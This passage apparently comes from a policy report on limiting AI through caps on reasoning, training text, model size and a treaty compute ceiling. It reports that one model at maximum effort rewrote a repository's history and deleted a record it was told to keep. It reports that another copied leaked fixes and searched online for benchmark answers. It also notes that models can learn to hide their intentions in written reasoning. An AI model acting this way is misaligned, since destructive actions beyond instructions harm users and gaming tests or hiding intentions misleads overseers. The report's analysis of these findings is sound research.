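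Models do not check their own work reliably. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings in eight recent models. At high effort the models checked themselves more, but the checks could miss important problems. In one task, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower setting but failed at maximum effort, where it checked more yet rewrote a code repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

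Sun and colleagues ran each model at its lowest effort and retried at the highest only if the attempt failed an external check. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did no better overall than random allocation.

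### The running cost

Whether longer reasoning takes less compute than training a larger model depends on how often people use the model. Suppose gpt-oss-120b needs 1,000 tokens for an answer and gpt-oss-20b needs 14,400 to do as well, which is the ratio on GPQA Diamond. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, the small model needs 9.4 × 10^13 more operations per answer. Artificial Analysis lists prices of $0.30 per million output tokens for the small model and $0.595 for the large one, so the small model's answer costs 0.43 cents, compared with 0.06 cents for the large model's.

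Ruiloba Portilla's figures imply that training the small model took 4.4 × 10^24 fewer operations than training the large one. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 time for the large model and a little over a tenth of that for the small one, a saving of about $3.8 million if an hour costs $2.

| | Operations | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in training | 4.4 × 10^24 | 3.8 million |
| Extra for 1 million answers | 9 × 10^19 | 3,700 |
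| Extra for 1 billion answers | 9 × 10^22 | 3.7 million |
| Extra for 1 billion answers a day for a year | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 billion |

The extra cost would be small for a research group that needs a million answers. A company serving a billion answers a day would spend the money it saved on training in about a day, though it would take 47 days to use up the computing operations it saved. The money runs out sooner because chips do less useful work per hour when generating text than in training, and because prices also cover idle hardware and profit.

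Users also have to wait. At the 177 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, 14,400 tokens take 81 seconds. Sun and colleagues valued waiting time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, so the wait costs 76 cents, far more than the tokens cost. This estimate is too high if the user can do something else in the meantime.

Heavy use can also favor a small model, if its developer is allowed to train it for longer. Sardana and colleagues calculated that a developer who expects a model to process two trillion tokens in use could match a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one trained on more text, using 17% less total compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that when the budget must also cover repeated attempts, the best model is even smaller and trained on even more text. Developers could still use this approach under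 a cap on size, but a tight cap on training compute would rule out much of it.

### Long reasoning and the safety motive

Long reasoning may restore the ability to search that a cap was supposed to remove. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that penalizing running time would make a model less likely to learn to search. A model that has to answer at once has little time to search, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, 24 in gpt-oss-20b and 36 in gpt-oss-120b. After 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the smaller model has done up to 480,000 layers of computation in sequence, each able to build on earlier results. That is about 13,000 times as many layers as the larger model can use for an immediate answer.

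Higher reasoning effort can also lead a model to look up answers more often. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history sometimes contained the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of the apparent gain from reasoning probably came from copying. Even then, the model tried to find answers online in 68.2% of tasks.

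People can read written reasoning, but not a plan held in a network's internal state. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) found signs that gpt-oss-120b does less revision inside the network per token at higher reasoning effort, and suggests that computation may shift from the layers into the text. Reading that text is a safeguard only if it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI avoided training either gpt-oss model's reasoning to look acceptable, because earlier research had found that models under such pressure could learn to hide their intentions and still misbehave.

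### A cap on reasoning length

Someone worried about serial computation could limit reasoning directly. Holding gpt-oss-120b to low reasoning effort would lower its scores by 42 points on AIME 2025, 14.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 13 on GPQA Diamond, 10 on Humanity's Last Exam, 5 on HealthBench and 4 on MMLU. Replacing it with gpt-oss-20b at high effort would lower scores by only 1 point on AIME and 2 on SWE-bench Verified, but by 15 on HealthBench. A limit on reasoning therefore mostly hurts mathematics and programming, while a limit on size mostly hurts work that depends on knowledge.

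Limiting both model size and reasoning effort would lower the AIME score from 92.5% to 37.1%. A looser cap on reasoning would reduce scores much less, since at medium effort the small model scores 72.1% and the large one 80.0%. Banning reasoning would reduce scores more than the low setting does. According to Ruiloba Portilla, a model without reasoning would need about ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on GPQA and two mathematics tests.

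Agents could get around a limit on reasoning per call by making more calls. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at low effort. It also cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off, mainly because it reread its growing history at each call. An effective cap would have to count every step an agent takes on a task, as well as the reasoning it writes before each step.

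## A fixed or filtered stock of text

A developer or a law could limit the text a model learns from without limiting the model's size or reasoning. The limit could be on the amount of text, for example 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, or on its content, for example by excluding text about virology and hacking.

Limiting the amount of training text makes a model worse at predicting everything. The hope is that a weaker predictor is less likely to plan. Filtering the text by content still lets the model become strong in general, but withholds particular knowledge, such as knowledge of weapons or, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested, whatever people have written since AI systems became common.

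### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much the extra passes help. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters, and some runs went to 1,500 passes. One comparison used two models with 8.7 billion parameters, each trained on about 178 billion tokens. The first was trained only on new text, while the second was trained on 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss just 0.5% higher.

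Their formula replaces D, the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula, with a smaller effective amount:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at 15.4. Each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, ten passes 7.8 times and sixteen passes 10.6 times. The limit for any number of passes is 16.4 times. The team estimated that meaningful gains end at about 16 passes, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the same work as showing no gain after 40.

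The formula is too generous in one respect. With enough passes a model overfits, which means that it memorizes details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The 2023 formula allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful, and the team left out runs in which they clearly did harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting:

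L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U.

D here counts every token processed, including repeats, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model can more easily memorize a small text. This is the simplest of three versions of the formula, and the most detailed has three more fitted constants. To test the detailed version, the researchers used it and the 2023 formula to find the best model size and number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, then trained both models. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes. The detailed version gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model's loss was 0.09 nats lower.

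Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes. This gives about 16 passes for an eight-billion-parameter model that processes 15 trillion tokens, but only five for a trillion-parameter model that processes the same number. The models behind this formula had at most 361 million parameters, so both figures are long extrapolations.

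### What a tenfold cut costs

A rule could cut the training text of the eight-billion-parameter model from 15 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted constants to web text and found E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488, and 0.3527 for both exponents. With these constants, the text term is 0.034 nats for 15 trillion fresh tokens and 0.076 for 1.5 trillion, so the cut raises the predicted loss by 0.042 nats if the model reads everything once. If the model reads the smaller set ten times, the effect is the same as 7.8 × 1.5 trillion, or 11.7 trillion, fresh tokens. The text term is then 0.037 nats, and the cut raises the predicted loss by only 0.003 nats.

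The table also includes a hundredfold cut. The table's last column uses the penalty Chai and Xiong measured, converted to nats by assuming four bytes per token.

| Unique text | Extra loss, one pass | Extra loss with repetition, 2023 formula | Extra loss with repetition, penalty included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 150 billion tokens | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0.07 |

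For 150 billion tokens, the calculation with the 2023 formula uses a hundred passes over the text. The formula that includes the penalty gives the lowest loss at about nine passes, and further training makes the model worse. Under either formula, cutting the text to a tenth raises a small model's average loss by almost nothing, far less than the 0.14 nats or more that separate it from a trillion-parameter model. But the developer saves no compute, because ten passes over a tenth of the text take as many operations as one pass over all of it.

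A large model would lose much more from the same cut. With a trillion parameters and ten passes over 1.5 trillion tokens, the penalty is about 0.4 nats. That figure is unreliable because it lies so far outside the measurements, but the direction is well supported. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the loss from limited text grows with model size. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formulas put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and using more compute in any way they considered raised the predicted loss. A ceiling on text therefore also limits how large a model is worth training. It adds little to the effect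 of a size ceiling already in place.

Average loss also hides the removal of rare facts. If a rule removes nine tenths of all documents at random, a fact that appears in five documents has a 59% chance of disappearing altogether (0.9^5), and a fact that appears in 20 has a 12% chance. Training on the remaining text ten times doesn't restore the missing facts, although a search tool might.

### Getting more out of a fixed corpus

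Most training methods assume plenty of text, but researchers have recently found better ones for when text is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. Ordinary methods, with the number of passes and the model size tuned, reached a loss of about 3.75 nats at best. The researchers then made three changes.

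The first change was much stronger regularization, a term for methods that discourage memorizing. The researchers used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions. They estimated that loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models in this ensemble increased. The third change was to distill an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, into a single model of the same size, which kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

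Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as data efficiency, or how many times more text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. The 3.17 limit corresponds to 5.17 times, but reaching it would require infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reached 3.75 times. Their largest experiments used 1.6 billion unique tokens, roughly a nine-thousandth of the 15 trillion in the worked example. Their fitted trends suggest that the advantage would stay about the same with more text, but four points over an eightfold range are weak evidence for that.

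They got a larger gain when they trained an existing model further on specialized text. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, repeated several times, and combined eight such models. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens. A limit on specialized text may therefore restrict a determined developer much less than the token count suggests.

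Several papers from 2026 went further, again with little text:

- Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They saved a version of the model every two passes and used each version as the teacher for the next. Combining the versions gave a data efficiency of about 12.9 times, but took 960 passes in total.
- Xu and colleagues also had the model predict text in which they had hidden some of the preceding words. This was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text.
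- Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, updated the model after smaller batches of text and cut the documents into different sequences on each pass. With these and a few other changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 passes instead of 8, and its loss on new text fell from 3.12 to 2.95.

The methods need extra computation, parameters and time, which a rule about text would not cover. An ensemble has to run every member for each token it predicts. Even 16 of the models that Mandal and colleagues combined would have 29 billion parameters in total, so a limit on size could rule out an ensemble that a limit on text allows. Training with small batches is slow because each update has to wait for the one before, and there is a limit to how much extra chips can shorten the wait. Min estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens would need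 more than 20 years to get close to its best result.

Developers can also replace some of the missing text with text of another kind. Muennighoff and colleagues filled up to half of the training data with Python code, and scores on natural-language tasks did not fall. They suggested that doubling the data with code and then training on all of it four times would be about as good as having eight times as much unique text. They also found that training almost twice on only the quarter of a web collection that a Wikipedia-trained model predicted best gave better results than using unfiltered text.

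### Text that repeats itself

Token counts exaggerate how much distinct text there is, because people write the same things many times in different words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argued that the effect depends on the model being trained. They measured how documents and their translations would each change a model's parameters in training. For weak models, the changes from a document and its translation were no more alike than those from two unrelated English documents. For stronger models, the two pushed the parameters in similar directions, so the second document added less new information.

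They also compared 192 million educational web pages from a collection that had already had its duplicates removed. As the sample grew, the average page became more similar to its closest match. The similarity rose at a predictable rate at first, but much faster in samples of more than about ten million pages.

In their theory, n documents that express K different meanings are worth only

n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)

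independent documents, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model treats two versions of one meaning as the same. Suppose there are a billion documents and 100 million meanings. At ρ = 0.1 the documents are worth 500 million independent ones, and at ρ = 0.5 only 167 million. A random tenfold cut, to 100 million documents, would leave the equivalent of 91 million and 67 million. The more capable model would lose a factor of only 2.5, against 5.5 for the weaker one.

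If this is right, a tenfold cut removes less than it appears to, and uncapped rivals gain less than they might expect from collecting more web text. A shortage of text can still hurt large models. When Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on small pools of documents, the smallest were barely affected, but the penalty rose quickly with size. The pools contained exact repeats, which the paper describes as a worst case, because models this small can't recognize paraphrases and so can't be used to test their effect.

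### Openly licensed text

Because of copyright, some developers already limit the text they train on. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected 7.6 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or that its owners have licensed for anyone to use. It comes from 30 sources, including research papers, code, court decisions, patents, parliamentary debates and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The team used this text to train two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of compute and without this restriction.

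The rule therefore reduced general ability only slightly at that scale. The losses are more likely to be in particular subjects. The collection contains little modern fiction, journalism or personal writing, because few web pages carry an open license and most of the books are old. When the team gathered the text in late 2024, American copyright had expired only on books published before 1929.

The comparison also doesn't account for the limit on the amount of text. At four bytes per token, the collection holds about 1.9 trillion tokens before filtering, an eighth of what Meta used for its eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. By the estimates above, a model of that size could make up nearly all the difference by training on the same text repeatedly. A much larger model probably couldn't, so a frontier developer's model would lose far more under the rule than Comma did.

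How people select the text matters too. Kandpal and colleagues compared their collection with three earlier openly licensed ones and found that models trained on theirs were considerably better. One of the three, Common Corpus, was almost as large, but it covered more languages and contained much less English.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A narrower filter can remove text on one subject and keep the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biological weapons by filtering text on hazardous biology out of the training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models scored much lower on proxy tests of hazardous knowledge, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

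The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which often removes refusals that the developer added at the end of training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected by other methods. They could still understand and use dangerous information that appeared in their input, for instance from a search tool.

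Filtering had a much weaker effect on hacking. In October 2026 Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the filter removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth.

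The remaining gain probably came from better programming and reasoning in general. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in later training, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as repairing it, so a developer can't filter out all the relevant material without sacrificing programming ability. It is harder to tell how much the filter reduced the model's abilities in other areas. K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the Progress Index in December, but that ranking doesn't show how the unfiltered version would have done.

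The biology and hacking cases differ in several ways that could explain the results. The biology models were more than 400 times smaller, and their developers filtered the text from the start, whereas Moonshot began with a base model that had presumably already been trained on text about cyberattacks. The kind of knowledge probably matters too. A laboratory procedure contains details that a model can't easily work out from other text, while an exploit follows from how the program works. If so, filters work better on facts than on skills, and they will work less well as models get better at reasoning. Filtering would then be a poor way to prevent planning, because planning is a skill and almost any text about people contains examples of it.

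### Text written by models

A developer under either kind of cap can use a model to generate more text. If the cap covers only text written by people, the new text doesn't count toward it. If the model generating the text was trained on more data than the cap allows, the new text can also pass on some of what that model learned from the extra data.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much this helps. They again started with 200 million tokens of web text, and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of the 164,000 documents in the style of an encyclopedia article, up to 32 times. A model with 300 million parameters trained on both the originals and the rewritten versions reached a loss of 3.41 on ordinary web text, compared with 3.55 from the originals alone. This is a data efficiency of 1.48 times, meaning that the about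 3.7 billion tokens of rewritten text lowered the loss as much as another 96 million tokens of real text would have.

The gain had nearly leveled off by 32 versions of each document. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised data efficiency to 1.64 times. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times. The gains from these longer texts showed less sign of leveling off.

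It is unclear how much of this came from the original 200 million tokens and how much from Llama, which had been trained on trillions. The authors expect that a model trained only on the permitted text could produce similar gains, if there were enough of it to train a competent writer. Their 2025 experiments provide some evidence for this. A 300-million-parameter model generated new text from memory, and a fresh model of the same size, trained on that text and the original 200 million tokens, did better than the first. Because no outside knowledge was added, the second model must have made better use of the information in the original tokens.

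Other researchers have found that models get worse when they train on the output of earlier models, an effect called model collapse. Kim and colleagues avoided it by mixing in the real text. But generated text runs out of variety sooner than text written by people. Kazdan and colleagues found that in a collection of 44 million generated documents, the faster rise in similarity began at about a tenth of the size at which it began in human text. A capped developer can therefore stretch a fixed stock of text by a modest factor by adding generated text, but the experiments give no reason to expect unlimited growth.

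Generated text does more to weaken a limit on what training data may contain. A model trained on text about cyberattacks can write lessons, exercises and worked solutions on the subject, and a filter that looks for copies of known documents won't recognize them. A rule that prevented this would have to cover the training data of every model that contributed text. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar for copyright, leaving out text generated by language models because it was not yet settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce text that is free to use.

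## Specialized predictors that are already small

A developer can train a model on a single subject, the reverse of filtering one subject out of a general model. Some of the best scientific predictors are models of this kind with well under a billion parameters, so an eight-billion-parameter cap would not constrain their developers today.

### Weather

Weather services have traditionally made forecasts by solving the equations of atmospheric physics on supercomputers. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind model with 36.7 million parameters that learns from past weather instead. The model uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, on a grid with points about 28 kilometers apart. It then repeats the step on its own predictions until it has a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one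 chip.

The researchers compared GraphCast with the best physics-based single forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. Some of that advantage could have come from blurring, because a forecast that falls between the possible outcomes has a smaller error on average. When the researchers blurred each forecast by the amount that most reduced its error, GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0%.

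Newer systems produce many forecasts at once to show the range of possible weather, and researchers score the whole range. The table lists Google's successive models.

| System | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (2022) | 37 million | Beat ECMWF's single forecast on 90% of targets |
| GenCast (2023) | 57 million | Beat ECMWF's ensemble on 96.5% of targets, with 4.7% lower error on average |
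| WeatherNext 2 (2025) | 4 copies of 180 million | Beat the same ensemble on over 99% of targets, with more than 10% lower error on average |
| WeatherNext 3 (2026) | 2 copies of roughly 430 million | About 5% lower error than WeatherNext 2 in the upper air |

The size of WeatherNext 3 is an estimate from its published width and depth, assuming that parameter count is proportional to depth times the square of width. The same rule predicts WeatherNext 2's size from GenCast's to within about 7%.

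The leading system has therefore grown more than twentyfold in four years, but size accounts for only part of the improvement. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method behind WeatherNext 2 and also reports results for a version as small as GenCast. That version's error was on average 4% lower than GenCast's, which is probably most of the difference between the two systems in the table.

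New data also helped WeatherNext 3 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), which added satellite images and readings from weather stations. At stations the model had never seen, its temperature error fell by up to 30% at short lead times, compared with a 5% improvement in the upper air. In a six-week comparison in summer 2026, its upper-air forecasts for the first week ahead were also about 10% better than those of ECMWF's own learned ensemble. For tropical cyclones, however, its range of forecasts was too narrow, and the team suspected that the larger model had overfitted.

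Overfitting is a risk because the standard weather archive has only about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, matched GraphCast with a simple 204-million-parameter model that took about six hours to train on 32 graphics processors. They then used their fitted scaling law to choose two larger models, with 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters, trained on about 6 and 14 passes through the data. Both finished with a higher loss than the law predicted, most likely because the training data was repeated too many times.

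*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five designs and found that extra compute helped more when spent on longer training than on more parameters. Larger models still have some advantages. Aurora, the largest of the five, has 1.3 billion parameters in its usual form. Its design gained the most from longer training, with ten times as much data cutting its loss by a factor of up to 3.2. It was behind GraphCast's design at 30 terabytes of training data but ahead at 100.

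Small weather models also seem to predict rare events well. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that GenCast predicted extreme temperatures much better than ECMWF's physics-based system, although it forecast them slightly too often.

The parameter counts leave out much of what these forecasts depend on, though. GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with a physics-based model, and it needs a similar reconstruction of current conditions to start each forecast. A weather model gets through its input much of the knowledge that a language model has to store in its parameters.

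### Stellar spectra

Narrow predictors can improve very quickly with scale and still have little need for a large model. Astronomers estimate a star's temperature and composition by comparing its light with spectra computed from physics. Those computations are slow, so Różański and Ting (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra*, trained neural networks to imitate them. The networks had between 70 thousand and 31 million parameters and used up to 100,000 computed spectra for training.

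Ten times the compute divided the squared error by about 5.7, or by 7.4 in the smaller runs, where no model saw a spectrum twice. The typical error is the square root of the squared error, so it fell by a factor of 2.4 to 2.7. The Chinchilla formula for language models implies that ten times the compute divides the reducible loss by only about 1.4. The two kinds of error are in different units, but the error in predicting spectra fell much faster with added compute. One likely reason is that the same star always gives the same computed spectrum, whereas text is partly unpredictable and full of rare facts.

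Różański and Ting's formulas also show how large a model astronomers need. For a target squared error E, the training compute and the best model size are

C = 7.1 × 10^11 × E^(−1/0.87) and N = (C / (1.5 × 10^6))^0.61.

Real observations are rarely accurate to better than 1%, so an emulator with an error of 0.1% adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. An error of 0.1% corresponds to E = 10^−6, which takes about 5.6 × 10^18 operations and 47 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the eight-billion-parameter ceiling.

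Różański and Ting calculated that a shortage of data would slow this steep improvement at about a billion parameters and three million spectra. By then the emulator's error would also be approaching the numerical error of the physics program it imitates. They thought a better reason to build larger models was that, after training on simplified spectra that take little compute to produce, they might adapt more easily to realistic ones. They didn't test whether size helps with that.

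### Proteins

With proteins, a larger model can predict better and be less useful. Protein language models treat a protein as text written in an alphabet of 20 amino acids, and they learn by predicting amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Biologists use them to judge whether a mutation will damage a protein, often with the score

ln p(mutant) − ln p(natural),

where p is the probability that the model gives each amino acid at that position. A strongly negative score suggests damage.

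*Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* compared such scores from the ESM family of models with laboratory measurements on 94 human proteins. Accuracy rose with model size and peaked at 650 million parameters, although the family includes a model with 15 billion. To explain this, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* that the scores work best when the model's probabilities match the variation that evolved among related proteins. For most proteins, this happens when the model gives the natural sequence a moderate probability. A model that has nearly memorized the sequence gives every mutation a low probability, so its scores are less useful for distinguishing harmful mutations from harmless ones.

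A size cap could therefore improve performance on this task even as it raised the loss. Information about a protein's three-dimensional structure also helps more than extra parameters. In *VenusMutHub*, a comparison across hundreds of small experiments, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 was the best model that used only the sequence. On the largest datasets, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.29 with the measurements, compared with 0.36 for the best model that also used structure.

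*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025), however, reports that loss keeps falling as these models grow and argues that much larger ones would do better. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) report a conflicting result on loss in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* They trained a 35-million-parameter model that predicted sequences about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion parameters.

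The largest ESM-2 models may also have had too little data. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* notes that their developers didn't increase the training data along with model size, so performance could peak at a larger size if large models had more. But *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* found that larger models weren't systematically better at predicting the properties of antibody drugs, with only slight gains for heat resistance and immune reactions. For now, a developer who wants to predict the effects of mutations has little reason to exceed a billion parameters.

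### A tiny model for puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests measure abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters and solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. It scored higher than o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters.

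The model has only two layers, but it uses them many times. It starts with a draft answer and a set of internal notes. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the current notes, and then uses the notes to revise the draft. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. An earlier 27-million-parameter model, which used two networks working at different speeds, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites later analyses that attributed most of that model's success to the repetition rather than the two-network design.

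Like the Sokoban networks, this model shows that a cap on parameters doesn't cap the number of computing steps.

The Tiny Recursive Model won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC competition, but general models soon overtook it. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, though on a different selection of puzzles from the one used to test the tiny model. GPT-5.2 can also write programs and answer questions about law, while the tiny model needs separate training for each kind of puzzle. The tiny model's success shows that a small network can learn a narrow skill surprisingly well, but not that it could match larger models once they had learned the skill too.

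### Forecasting world events

People who want a safe predictor often hope to ask it about wars, elections, markets or new technology. These questions differ from weather forecasting in ways that favor larger models. Every weather snapshot has the same variables at the same million or so grid points, and the same physics connects one snapshot to the next. Questions about world events have no common format, and one may depend on a country's constitution and the next on a drug trial, so a forecaster needs many of the rare facts that small language models lack. There are also far fewer past questions with known answers to learn from.

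Researchers usually grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is a floor, like the irreducible loss of text. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and one who answers 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Small differences in score can therefore reflect large differences in judgment.

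The available results suggest that scale helps. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, found in 2024 that language models' scores improved roughly with the logarithm of their training compute. In October 2025 the best-scoring language model on the test was GPT-4.5, a very large model that doesn't write out long reasoning. It scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (lower scores are better). If the superforecasters had given the true probabilities, this gap of 0.02 would mean that GPT-4.5 was typically off by about 14 percentage points.

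Specialized training and access to the news can close much of the gap in forecasting between small and large models. At the end of 2025, Chandak, Goel and colleagues released OpenForecaster 8B, which has eight billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on questions generated from news reports and gave it relevant articles to read before each forecast. On events from May to August 2025, it matched much larger commercial models. All these models now have newer competitors. A fair test of size would also need to give the same training and articles to models from one family, ranging from small to very large.

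Until someone runs that test, event forecasting looks more like language than like weather in how much it needs a large model. The accuracy lost to a size cap probably varies with the question. The loss should be small for quantities with long numerical records, such as flu cases or electricity demand, and for short-term questions that can nearly be answered from recent news. It is likely to be largest for unusual questions that depend on obscure facts.

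The safety case is also weaker for these forecasts than for weather. GraphCast doesn't train on human writing, so it has no opportunity to learn about human plans or AI systems. Even a model with only eight billion parameters has to learn how people plan and deceive if it is to forecast elections or wars.

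## A treaty limit of 10^24 operations

A cap on training compute (C ≈ 6 × N × D) limits the product of a model's size and the amount of its training text, so a developer can still increase one by reducing the other. The most detailed proposal for a strict cap comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States, China and as many other countries as possible would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

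### What the draft allows

The treaty sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 operations on further training of a model that already exists.
- Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 operations must report it first and disclose the code and data. The run can start only after American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing.

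Smaller runs need no permission. Each training operation counts the same at lower numerical precision, even though it uses fewer computing resources. The treaty's technical body could exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the top limit.

Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, which is just within the limit. Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10^24, would be at about three times the limit. With 10^24 operations and no other restriction, the compute-optimal size is about 40 billion parameters using the 2022 Chinchilla constants and about 95 billion using the 2024 refit.

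To enforce the limits, governments would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small private cluster could not practically exceed the main limit.

Unlike the other ceilings in this report, this one would let people keep using existing models, including the strongest, so new models would have to compete with them. Developers could also keep the old models up to date with further training. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters on each token, so 10^23 operations would be enough to train it on about 520 billion more tokens, a thirtieth of the number it was originally trained on.

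### The reasons for the numbers

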